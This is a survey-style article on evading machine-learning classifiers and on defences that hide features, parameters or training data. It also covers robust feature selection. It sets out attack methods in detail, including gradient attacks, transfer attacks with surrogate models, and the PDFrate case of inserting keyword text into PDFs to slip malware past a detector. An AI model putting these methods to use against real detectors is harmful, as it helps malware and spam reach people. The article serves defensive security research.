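# Defending classifiers against white-box evasion by hiding or obfuscating features and parameters

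## What a white-box attacker knows and what a defender can hide

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes: email into spam and legitimate mail, software into harmful and harmless, photographs by the object they show. Most classifiers now learn their sorting rule from labelled examples. An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time, once training is over, so that the trained model gives the wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example, usually on condition that the change stays within a fixed limit. (Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, are a separate subject.)

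Research on evasion began before deep networks made it famous. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Spammers misspelt the words that gave them away and added harmless ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images, and when filter makers began to run character recognition on the images, spammers added noise to defeat it. Around 2013 two groups independently found a general method to replace such tricks. Biggio and colleagues wanted to evade malware and spam detectors. Christian Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks respond to, and found that almost invisible changes to an image altered the network's answer, although they had expected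 that only visible changes to the pictured objects would.

Both groups used the model's internals to compute their changes, which suggests hiding those internals as a defence. A designer can choose, coarsen, randomise or encrypt the features, or can keep the parameters behind a query interface or inside a device. How far this helps depends on what there is to know about a classifier and how much of that an attacker can succeed without knowing.

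### From input to decision

A toy spam filter has all the parts that matter. The raw data are the characters of a message. The filter turns them into features, the measured properties of the input that the model uses. Here there are five, one for each word in the filter's dictionary, and a feature equals 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. Training has produced a weight for each:

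prize +2, claim +1.5, urgent +1, meeting −1.5, invoice −1

These numbers are the model's parameters. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the words it contains, and the filter flags any message that scores above 1.

A message containing "prize", "claim" and "urgent" scores 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, which is above the threshold of 1, so the filter flags it. An attacker who knows the weights deletes "prize", which lowers the score to 2.5, and adds "meeting", which lowers it to 1.0. The score is no longer above the threshold, so the message passes, though it still urges the reader to claim something.

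*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) defines the best evasion as the smallest change that gets the input across the decision threshold, measured for word features by the number of words changed. The attack above changes two words, and no one-word change to this message would work. With five words there are ten pairs of changes, of which two work: deleting "prize" and adding "meeting", or deleting "prize" and "claim". An attacker who knows the dictionary but not the weights, and picks a pair at random, therefore succeeds one time in five. One who does not know the dictionary may waste changes on words the filter ignores.

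An attacker who doesn't know the weights can use the filter's feedback instead. If the filter returns its score, the attacker can work out all the weights from six queries: the original message and five copies, each with a different one of the five words added or removed. If the filter returns only its verdict, every copy with one word changed is still labeled spam, so the attacker has to try changing pairs of words, but at most nine pairs.

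Larger models have the same stages. An image classifier's input features are pixels, and a deep network computes further features from them in its hidden layers. Biggio and Roli describe a vision system for the iCub humanoid robot in which a separate classifier recognised 28 household objects, using the output of a network's second-to-last layer as its features. "Feature" can therefore mean a property that a designer chose or one that a network learned.

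### Four things to know about a classifier

Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items, θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data and X is the feature set. f is the learning algorithm, including the kind of model it produces and the objective it minimises, and w is the trained parameters. A hat marks any item that the attacker lacks and has to estimate. The usual names for attackers correspond to the number of estimated items.

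| Attacker | Training data (D) | Features (X) | Algorithm (f) | Parameters (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | knows | knows | knows | knows |
| Grey-box with surrogate data | collects similar data | knows | knows | estimates |
| Grey-box with surrogate learner | collects similar data | knows | guesses | estimates |
| Black-box | collects similar data | knows in part | guesses | estimates |

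Even the attacker in the last row knows something about the target, and Biggio and Roli argue that every attacker does. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its input is pixels. Anyone attacking a malware detector must at least find out whether it analyzes a program's code or its behavior when run, because inserting code that never executes has no effect on a detector that analyzes behavior.

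Some papers divide the list more finely. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) adds a fifth item, the classifier's feedback to queries, which is worth listing, as the spam filter shows. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, includes under features both the feature set and the procedure that computes and selects it. A defender can alter or conceal this procedure while the raw input stays public. Evaluations have not usually treated the procedure as secret. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), they often assume that the attacker knows at least the feature representation and the learning algorithm.

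The colour names vary more between papers than the list does. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses the same four items but applies "black-box" to an attacker who knows only the features, whom Biggio and Roli would call grey-box. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) describe a grey-box attacker who has the architecture and the actual training data and lacks only the defence's secret settings. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also allows "grey-box" to describe someone who has the model and its parameters but not the data. A claim that a defence "resists grey-box attacks" therefore means little unless its author states which of the four items the attacker has.

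### Two attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate how to evade it, by searching for the altered input that makes the model most wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far that input may differ from the original, in a stated measure. For the spam filter, the measure was the number of words. For images, it is usually the largest change to any single pixel.

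The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(w, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, and J the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The attacker computes it by backpropagation, as in training, but continues back to the input instead of stopping at the weights. Taking the sign keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and multiplying by ε then moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss.

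For a linear model the method is exact, because the gradient is the same everywhere and its signs come from the weights. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn, so many changes that are each too small to notice add up. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered with ε = 0.25.

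The same arithmetic shows how much an attacker gains by knowing the weights. An attacker who moves each pixel up or down by coin toss shifts the score by zero on average and, if the weights are of equal size, typically by about εm√n in either direction. On a 28 × 28 image, n is 784, so an attacker who knows the weights can push the score 28 times as far with the same budget. Nearly all of that advantage comes from knowing the sign of each weight, which is one bit per pixel.

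Deep networks are not linear, so the slope at the starting point can mislead over a longer distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the slope at each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(w, xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, finds the gradient there, and moves each pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. (The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.) For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale that runs to 255. Seven steps could move a pixel by 14, so the projection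 is needed to keep the change within 8.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack and budget. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Because a stronger attack can lower the result, a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

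Researchers still use both methods as tests. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a new defence against FGSM, PGD at 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that many researchers treat as the most reliable check. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 entries run to 2024, and the most robust under a budget of 8/255 per pixel had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

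### Attacking without the parameters

The gradient formula contains w, and computing the gradient also requires the model structure and the features through which the input passes. The formula does not include the training data, so an attacker who has the parameters does not need the data for either attack. An attacker who lacks the parameters, however, can use the data to replace them.

The replacement is a surrogate model, which the attacker trains or obtains to stand in for the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses white-box methods to craft an adversarial example on the surrogate, then uses it on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, lists four sources of surrogates: another supplier's model for a similar task, a model the attacker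 trains on self-collected data, a copy rebuilt from the target's outputs, or the target itself, if someone has stolen it or offers it for download. Recovering parameters or a working copy from a model's outputs or files is called model extraction.

OWASP roughly estimates that an evasion attack takes thousands of queries without knowledge of the model, about a tenth as many with full knowledge, and none if it is transferred from another model. NIST puts recent black-box methods lower, typically under 1,000 queries. Transfer attacks are somewhat less reliable than white-box attacks. Seven steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy.

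An attacker working from estimates also has reason to aim past the threshold. The altered spam message scored exactly 1.0, so a small error in an estimated weight would have made the evasion fail. Adding "invoice" as well lowers the true score to 0, which leaves a margin of one point. Biggio and Roli argue against defining adversarial examples as minimal changes, because a real attacker will use the whole of a given budget to make the model as confidently wrong as possible, and such examples transfer better. They recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget to show where a defence fails.

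An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Without one, a defence can look stronger than it is, as happened in PDF malware detection. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that a transformation too complex to invert was hiding the true features. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was suited to linear classifiers, whereas the detector was nonlinear. An attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of the score shows which features to change and in which direction. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient to evade nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

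This accidental concealment is now called obfuscated gradients, or gradient masking, where gradients are misleading or vanish even though adversarial examples still exist. For instance, a step that rounds its input has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker can craft the adversarial example on a smoother surrogate model, or replace such a step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

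### Kerckhoffs's principle and what it leaves to hide

Real attackers often work without gradients. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring images rather than by optimisation. NIST, like Biggio and Roli, nevertheless recommends white-box tests because they measure the worst case. A defender seldom knows how much an attacker has learned, and an evaluation that assumes the attacker knows little is no longer valid if that assumption is wrong.

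Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers in the nineteenth century, held that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through staff, captured equipment or patient study, and they are harder to replace than a key. Taran and colleagues applied this principle to classifiers. The architecture, the training data and the defence itself may all be public, and security should rest on a secret key, which they want to be at least as unpredictable as the input it transforms.

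The principle creates a difficulty for anyone hiding a model from a white-box attacker, because such an attacker by definition knows everything, including the key. Taran and colleagues argue that every secure algorithm needs a secret, and conclude that defences against white-box attacks will rarely be used in practice. That conclusion is open to dispute, because a model can also resist attack by having fewer adversarial examples to find. But a defence that relies on hiding does need a secret. Withholding the spam filter's weights leaves the filter itself unchanged, so the message with "meeting" in place of "prize" still scores 1.0, and somebody is only less likely to write it.

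Trained parameters also make a poor key because anyone with similar data can learn a model that behaves much like the original. A cryptographic key is random, so outside data doesn't help an attacker guess it. Taran and colleagues therefore require their secret transformation to be independent of the training data.

A defender who takes the principle seriously has three options, and each comes with a different attacker.

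A designer who **keeps no secret** assumes that the attacker holds all four items and tries to make them less useful. For example, the designer can spread weight over many features so that an evasion needs more changes, or discard fine detail that could hide a perturbation. Adversarial training, the main defence that needs no secret, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it as choosing the parameters that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. NIST counts it among the most promising mitigations, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench ranks under the 8/255 budget with undefended models of the same or a related architecture, and found an average drop of 7.6 percentage points.

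**The defender can draw fresh randomness for each input.** The attacker may know the whole procedure and its probabilities, but the model makes its random choice only after the input arrives. Suppose the spam filter ignores one of its five words, chosen at random for each message. It now catches the message with "meeting" in place of "prize" one time in five, when it ignores "meeting". An attacker who knows about the randomisation deletes "prize" and "claim" instead. The resulting message scores at most 1 whichever word the filter ignores, so it always passes, though it keeps less of the sales pitch. Attackers do the equivalent against image models by averaging gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

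A defender can **withhold a key or the parameters**. A key-based defence publishes its design but transforms each input with a secret key. Other defenders release only the model's answers, or keep the parameters in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory the rest of the device cannot read. Biggio and Roli class such measures as security by obscurity, though they do not dismiss them all, and regard them as defences against grey-box and black-box attackers. The protection depends on how hard it is to recover the secret or to attack using a surrogate model instead. Taran and colleagues say that an attacker who can read the output of the secret step in their scheme can easily discover the key or train a substitute for the step, so they assume that classification runs on a protected server, device or chip.

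## What secrecy about data, features or classifier is worth

The owner of a classifier can keep secrets without a key by not publishing the training data, the feature list or the type of model. Researchers measure what this secrecy is worth by giving an attacker some of these items, withholding others, and comparing the results.

### The PDFrate experiment

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tested evasion on PDFrate, a working website that rated PDF files for malicious content. PDFrate computed 202 features of a file, such as its size, the length of the author's name and the number of times certain keywords occurred. It then ran a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training files, and scored the file by the percentage of trees that voted "malicious".

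The attackers always knew 135 of the features and could alter 68 of them, 35 freely and 33 only by increasing them. They did this by inserting text between the PDF's index and the trailer at the end of the file. PDF readers skip this text because they start at the trailer, which gives the index's location, and jump straight to the index. PDFrate scanned every byte in order, so the inserted text changed its counts but left the document, and any malicious code in it, working as before. For example, inserting "obj obj" into a file with five "obj" keywords raised the count to seven.

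The experiment varied what the attackers knew about the training files and the classifier. PDFrate's training set of about 10,000 files was available for download. Attackers assumed not to have it used a substitute of the same size, with malicious files from the virus-scanning site VirusTotal and harmless ones from web searches. Attackers who knew the classifier trained a random forest with PDFrate's own settings, while the others trained a support vector machine (SVM), a quite different kind of model with a smooth score.

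Šrndić and Laskov used two attacks. In the first, a mimicry attack, the attacker copies the feature values of a harmless file into a malicious one. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and submitted the version that did best against the local model. The second attack follows the gradient of the local model's score while staying close to known harmless files. It works on an SVM but not on a random forest, whose score changes in jumps.

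They started from 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training, all but three of which scored 100%.

| Known besides the features | Local model | Median PDFrate score after the better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | SVM, substitute data | about 34% (gradient) |
| Classifier | Random forest, substitute data | 37% (mimicry) |
| Training data | SVM, original data | 29% (gradient) |
| Classifier and training data | Random forest, original data | 28% (mimicry) |

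The second row is higher than the first only because the gradient attack was unavailable. With mimicry alone, the median was 42% for attackers who knew neither item, 37% for those who knew the classifier, and 28% for those who knew both. When attackers could choose the method, withholding both items still let the median score fall by about 66 points, which left it about six points higher than when they knew both. If PDFrate had flagged files scoring above 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every case except mimicry with the least knowledge.

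PDFrate's designers expected evasion and proposed adding altered malicious files to the training set. Šrndić and Laskov tested this defense on a local copy of PDFrate. It worked when the defender had anticipated the attack, but accuracy fell below 10% when the attacker used a different one.

PDFrate was an easy target in some respects, because it was a research system with a published design and a fixed training set. The study also left out attackers with little knowledge of the features, because Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for that situation.

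### Why an attack on the wrong model works

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* helps explain why the SVM worked as a surrogate despite being a poor copy of PDFrate. It derives a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over from the surrogate to the target.

Suppose the attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance of at most ε. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the original input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by approximately δ · g. The attacker doesn't know g, so spends the whole budget in the direction of ĝ, which means that δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖. The target's loss then rises by

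Δℓ ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has ĝ = g, so cos θ = 1 and the rise is ε‖g‖.

Secrecy can reduce the gradient alignment cos θ, which is the fraction of the white-box effect that the transfer attack keeps. It does not reduce the length ‖g‖, which measures how sensitive the target is to changes in its input. As long as the approximation holds, an attacker with an alignment of 0.5 can make up for the missing knowledge by doubling the budget.

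Alignment can be high even when the surrogate is crude. In the toy spam filter, the gradient of the score is the list of weights: 2, 1.5, 1, −1.5 and −1. Suppose an attacker knows only which three words are suspicious and which two are innocent, and gives each a weight of +1 or −1. The alignment is 7 / (√5 × √10.5), or 0.97. If the attacker wrongly takes "invoice" for a suspicious word, the alignment is still 0.69. The coin-toss attack on 784 pixels typically has an alignment with a magnitude of only about 1/28.

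The paper tested the formula on handwritten 8s and 9s. Each target was trained on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, and the attacker sent no queries to the target. When the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and the transfer attack came closer to the error rate of a white-box attack. Simple surrogates trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data still caused similar error rates.

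The researchers trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model. The simple versions were mostly ones with stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that favours smoother functions. Among targets that could be attacked by gradient, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to evade. Among surrogates, the simple version usually worked better. A complex model's loss has many local peaks whose positions depend on the particular training sample, so an attacker may climb a peak that the target does not have. The paper measures this instability as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when the training set changes:

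V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

An attacker who knows little should therefore choose a simple surrogate, even though the attack then needs a larger perturbation. The same patterns appeared in Android malware detection, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app.

### When surrogates fail

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) found transfer much harder. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by knowledge of the features (F), the algorithm (A) and the training instances (I), and by leverage (L), which is the set of features the attacker can change. They restricted one of these four at a time and, under each restriction, made 100 attacks on a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits.

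| Restriction on the attacker | Success on the attacker's model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of pixels unknown | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of pixels unknown | 86% | 7% |
| Surrogate has one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate has half the neurons in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Only 70% of the training data known | 93% | 18% |
| Only 18% of pixels changeable | 80% | 4% |
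| Only 41% of pixels changeable | 80% | 34% |
| Only 62% of pixels changeable | 80% | 80% |

Hiding pixels hindered the attacker most, and Suciu and colleagues see feature secrecy as a promising defence. However, the effect did not grow when more pixels were hidden. The hidden pixels formed a frame three or six pixels wide along the edges of each handwritten digit image, and the outermost part of such an image is nearly all background. Without the three-pixel frame, the attacker lost little information about the digits but still failed 97 times in 100.

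Something other than the missing pixels must account for much of that failure. Every attacker in the table who had to train a surrogate succeeded at most 20% of the time, whichever item was missing, so not having the exact trained weights probably explains a good part of the drop. The choice of attack also matters. Suciu and colleagues used JSMA, which changes selected pairs of pixels to push the image towards one particular wrong class. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* used high-confidence attacks that accept any error, and these transfer more easily. A white-box success rate can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker with a surrogate will achieve, but better transfer attacks might succeed more often than those in the table.

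Limiting which features the attacker could change hurt the attack nearly as much as hiding features did, and it requires no secrecy. The limit stopped mattering once the attacker could change 62% of the pixels.

### Concealing the training records

Training data is often easier for an attacker to replace than anything else a defender can hide. The attacker needs only similar examples, and spam, malware and photographs are plentiful. Šrndić and Laskov trained an SVM on substitute data that classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, but the attack it guided still lowered the median score to about 34%.

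Without the original training data, the PDFrate attackers could not reliably predict how PDFrate would score their altered files. A local random forest trained on substitute files gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. When the attackers had the original data, the local forest's median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%. Hiding the training data therefore makes an attacker overconfident. This helps somewhat if a failed attempt exposes the attacker, but an attacker who expects the error can aim further past the threshold.

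Keeping training data secret should help more where comparable data are scarce. Suciu and colleagues give the example of commercial malware detectors that learn from proprietary data collected on customers' machines. Neither their digit experiment nor the PDFrate study tested such a case, since the attacker had thousands of suitable examples in both.

### Concealing the feature list

A surrogate that lacks a feature has a zero in its gradient where that feature should be. If the surrogate is otherwise perfect, the alignment formula gives

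cos θ = √(share of ‖g‖² that comes from the known features)

Hiding "prize", the heaviest word in the spam filter, removes 4 of the total 10.5 and leaves an alignment of √(6.5/10.5), or 0.79. With many features of equal weight, hiding a third of them leaves 0.82, and the defender would have to hide three quarters of them to halve the attacker's effect. These figures are for a linear model, but they help explain why PDFrate gained so little from its 67 undisclosed features, a third of all its features. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that defenders who rely on features of this kind have to hide a "critical mass" of knowledge about them.

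Their study also shows how an outsider can reconstruct a feature list:

1. They collected descriptions of 135 features from PDFrate's research paper and an accompanying technical report.
2. They wrote a search pattern to extract each feature from the raw bytes of a file, except for file size, which they read directly.
3. PDFrate displayed some of the metadata it had extracted from each submitted file. They uploaded test files with a wide range of values and corrected their patterns until the results agreed. The display gave away some keyword counts exactly.
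4. They trained a classifier on the reconstructed features and compared its results with the published ones and with scores from the website.

This took expert work, but Šrndić and Laskov considered it a minor obstacle for a motivated attacker. Most of the necessary information came from a research paper and a web page, so nobody had to break into a system. If the classifier runs on the user's device, an attacker may be able to read the features from the software instead.

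An attacker who knows a classifier's features may not be able to control each one independently. Adding text to a PDF increases its size, which shifts the relative positions of keywords. In one file, the attack required an author name of length zero, but other changes to the same field produced a name of 11 characters. Such side effects made the results hard to predict, though they did not prevent evasion.

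Hidden features probably help a defender most when an outsider cannot compute them from the file being classified. Suciu and colleagues say a typical commercial malware detector combines known features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as the program's reputation score. They found some support for feature secrecy, though in a poisoning attack on an Android malware detector rather than an evasion attack. An attacker who knew 20% or 60% of the features succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with 50% for one with full knowledge. They also warn that an attacker may still change a secret feature indirectly or find a substitute for it.

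Secrecy about features may also help a defender notice an attack. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that attackers learn too much from a very restrictive classifier. To evade it, they have to learn exactly what legitimate inputs look like, and their attacks then blend in with normal traffic. A simpler classifier with fewer features is easier to evade, but an attacker who evades it has learned less about legitimate inputs, so the defender can detect the attack more easily and retrain. Sethi and colleagues therefore propose hiding the importance of features, accepting some evasions in return for faster detection and recovery. This helps only if the defender is watching for attacks and the first few successful attacks do little harm.

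### Concealing the type of model

Attackers of PDFrate did well using an SVM as a substitute for its random forest. Similarly, in the handwriting experiments in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, small perturbations crafted against most other models also fooled random forests. One decision tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack changed the tree's answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more resistant in the Android tests, where the attacker changed only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree. This protection came from the structure of the forest and the limits on the attacker, so it would have remained even if the defender had announced the model type.

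Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether a defender could resist attacks built on common networks by using an unusual one. They used 20 image networks and 14 attack settings, and measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives two networks the same inputs and compares which of those inputs each network's layers represent similarly. On a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (complete similarity), pairs of networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57.

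Similarity between networks did not correlate consistently with transfer. SqueezeNet, for example, was most similar to MNASNet, yet some of the lowest transfer rates were between these two. A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers could predict the success of some attacks. Its predictions were within one percentage point of the true value 96% of the time for targeted attacks that used only a network's outputs, but only about 3% of the time for targeted attacks that used a network's internals.

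Network size was a better guide to how well attacks transferred. Attacks built on small, simple networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer well, and large networks were easier targets. The average success rate was 87% against the largest RegNet in the study and 68% against SqueezeNet. This agrees with the earlier finding about simple surrogates and complex targets. The absolute rates need more caution. Attacks on the networks they were made for also succeeded 87% of the time on average, but several attacks appear to have done better than that after transfer, which is hard to explain.

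A defender who keeps the model type secret therefore needs to test it against surrogates of several types. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every possible surrogate, and propose choosing some networks that are similar to the target and some that are dissimilar. They recommend more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, and suggest CKA similarity scores of at least 0.55 for the similar group and at most 0.35 for the dissimilar one. These cut-offs are about two standard deviations above and below the average that Klause and Bunzel measured, so few ordinary pairs of networks would fall into either group.

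Cox and Bunzel present a framework without new measurements. It uses similarity between models to predict whether attacks will transfer, a relationship that Klause and Bunzel could confirm only for some attacks. Testing with varied surrogates is still sensible because a real attacker may choose any of them. Such testing is especially important because a transfer attack needs no queries to the target, so the query limits and monitoring that OWASP recommends cannot reveal its preparation.

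## Choosing and weighting features so that knowing them helps less

An attacker who knows the toy spam filter's weights starts with "prize" because it has the largest weight. Without hiding the weights, a designer can make knowing them less useful by training the filter to rely less on any one word, or by choosing words that a spammer cannot easily do without. These defences vary a good deal in how much they reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

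### Training against an adversary who deletes features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) treat training a linear classifier as a game. One player chooses the weights w. The other sees the weights and, in each example, sets to zero the K features whose deletion does the most harm. The first player looks for the weights that do best against this opponent.

Take an example with features x and label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ towards the correct decision. A standard training loss, the hinge loss, is [1 − y w·x]₊, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The adversary's best move is to delete the K features with the largest contributions. If these add up to s, the loss becomes [1 − y w·x + s]₊, and training minimises

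½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ]₊

The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much the errors count against it. The awkward part is s, which is itself the result of a maximisation. Globerson and Roweis use a standard result, linear programming duality, to rewrite it as a minimisation:

s = min ( K z + Σⱼ vⱼ ), subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼ xⱼ

In the toy message the contributions are 2, 1.5 and 1, so an adversary with K = 2 deletes the largest two and removes 3.5. Setting z = 1.5 and v = (0.5, 0, 0) gives 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.5, and no permitted choice gives less. Because both levels are minimisations, a computer can solve the whole game as one quadratic program. The method, FDROP, needs roughly one variable for every feature of every training example, which limits it to about a thousand features and a thousand examples.

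Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with an ordinary linear SVM on pairs of handwritten digits that are hard to tell apart, training on 50 images per digit and deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels at test time. FDROP's error rate rose more slowly as more pixels were deleted. They also trained spam filters on 50 emails. On a public collection, FDROP made fewer errors than the SVM even when no words were deleted. On one author's email, FDROP did better until about 20 words were deleted. Beyond that, both filters did no better than giving every message the more common label.

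These tests were easier for the defender than the game. The digit test deleted pixels at random, whereas an attacker would choose which ones to delete. The experimenters also tuned K on held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images, so the defender knew how much damage to expect. FDROP also assumes that the adversary cannot add features, so it does not cover a spammer who inserts a word such as "meeting".

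In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) let features differ in value, as medical tests differ in price, and allow the adversary to delete any set whose total value stays within a limit. They also cap the largest weight, which forces the classifier to spread weight across more features. FDROP's penalty on squared weights still allows one large weight on a very informative feature. In their experiments, their method performed considerably better than FDROP.

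### Hardness of evasion and weight evenness

Researchers use two measures to compare how well classifiers resist a white-box attacker. Hardness of evasion is the average size of the smallest successful change:

S = average of c(x\*, x) over malicious inputs x

Here x\* is the closest input to x that the classifier accepts as legitimate, and c is the distance between them. For the toy message, c is two words.

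Weight evenness, an idea that goes back to work such as Kolcz and Teo (2009), *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, requires only the weights of a linear classifier:

E = 2/(d − 1) · ( d − Σₖ Fₖ )

Here d is the number of features, and Fₖ is the sum of the k largest absolute weights divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. E is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all features have equal absolute weight. The spam filter's absolute weights are 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, which add up to 7. F₁ to F₅ are therefore 2/7, 3.5/7, 5/7, 6/7 and 1, which add up to 3.36, so E = ½ × (5 − 3.36) = 0.82.

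Suppose the owner spreads the same total evenly, giving each word 1.4 and keeping the signs. Evenness rises to 1. The message now scores 4.2, and each edit lowers the score by 1.4. Two edits leave 1.4, still above the threshold of 1, so the attacker needs three. However, the change makes the filter less accurate. A legitimate message whose only listed word is "urgent" used to score 1 and pass, but it now scores 1.4 and the filter flags it.

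Removing features can undo the gain. If the filter keeps only "prize" and "meeting", with their original weights, the message scores 2. Deleting "prize" lowers the score to 0, and adding "meeting" lowers it to 0.5. Either edit alone is therefore enough to evade the filter, even though evenness has risen slightly, from 0.82 to 0.86.

The two measures also disagree on real data. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on samples of email and found almost no correlation between evenness and hardness of evasion. They suggest this is because evenness doesn't depend on which features malicious inputs contain or how far above the threshold those inputs score. Evenness is quick to compute, but a designer who wants to know how many changes an attacker needs has to simulate the attack.

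### Selecting features with the attacker in mind

Designers often discard features to save computing time or to stop a model from fitting noise, and they normally keep the subset that gives the best accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add hardness of evasion to that criterion:

θ\* = arg max G(θ) + λ S(θ), with exactly m features selected

θ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features are in use, G is the estimated accuracy without an attack, and λ sets how much security counts. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method searches one feature at a time:

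1. A forward search starts with no features and considers adding each one. A backward search starts with all of them and considers removing each one.
2. For every candidate, the program trains a classifier, measures its accuracy on held-out data, and attacks it to estimate S.
3. It divides λ by the largest S among the candidates, so that the balance does not shift as the feature set grows or shrinks.
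4. It makes the change with the highest combined score and repeats the process until m features are in use.

Zhang and colleagues tested the forward search on spam, using a linear SVM and a pool of 500 words. Of the λ values they tried, they chose the largest that lowered detection without an attack by at most one percentage point, at a threshold where the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. The attacker could change up to 20 words and either knew the whole classifier or knew only enough to train a surrogate on 500 emails. For subsets of 100 to 400 words, the new method detected significantly more of the altered spam than ordinary selection did, against both attackers, and the two methods were about equally accurate without an attack. But with 20 changed words, even the attacker with a surrogate could evade the filter almost every time.

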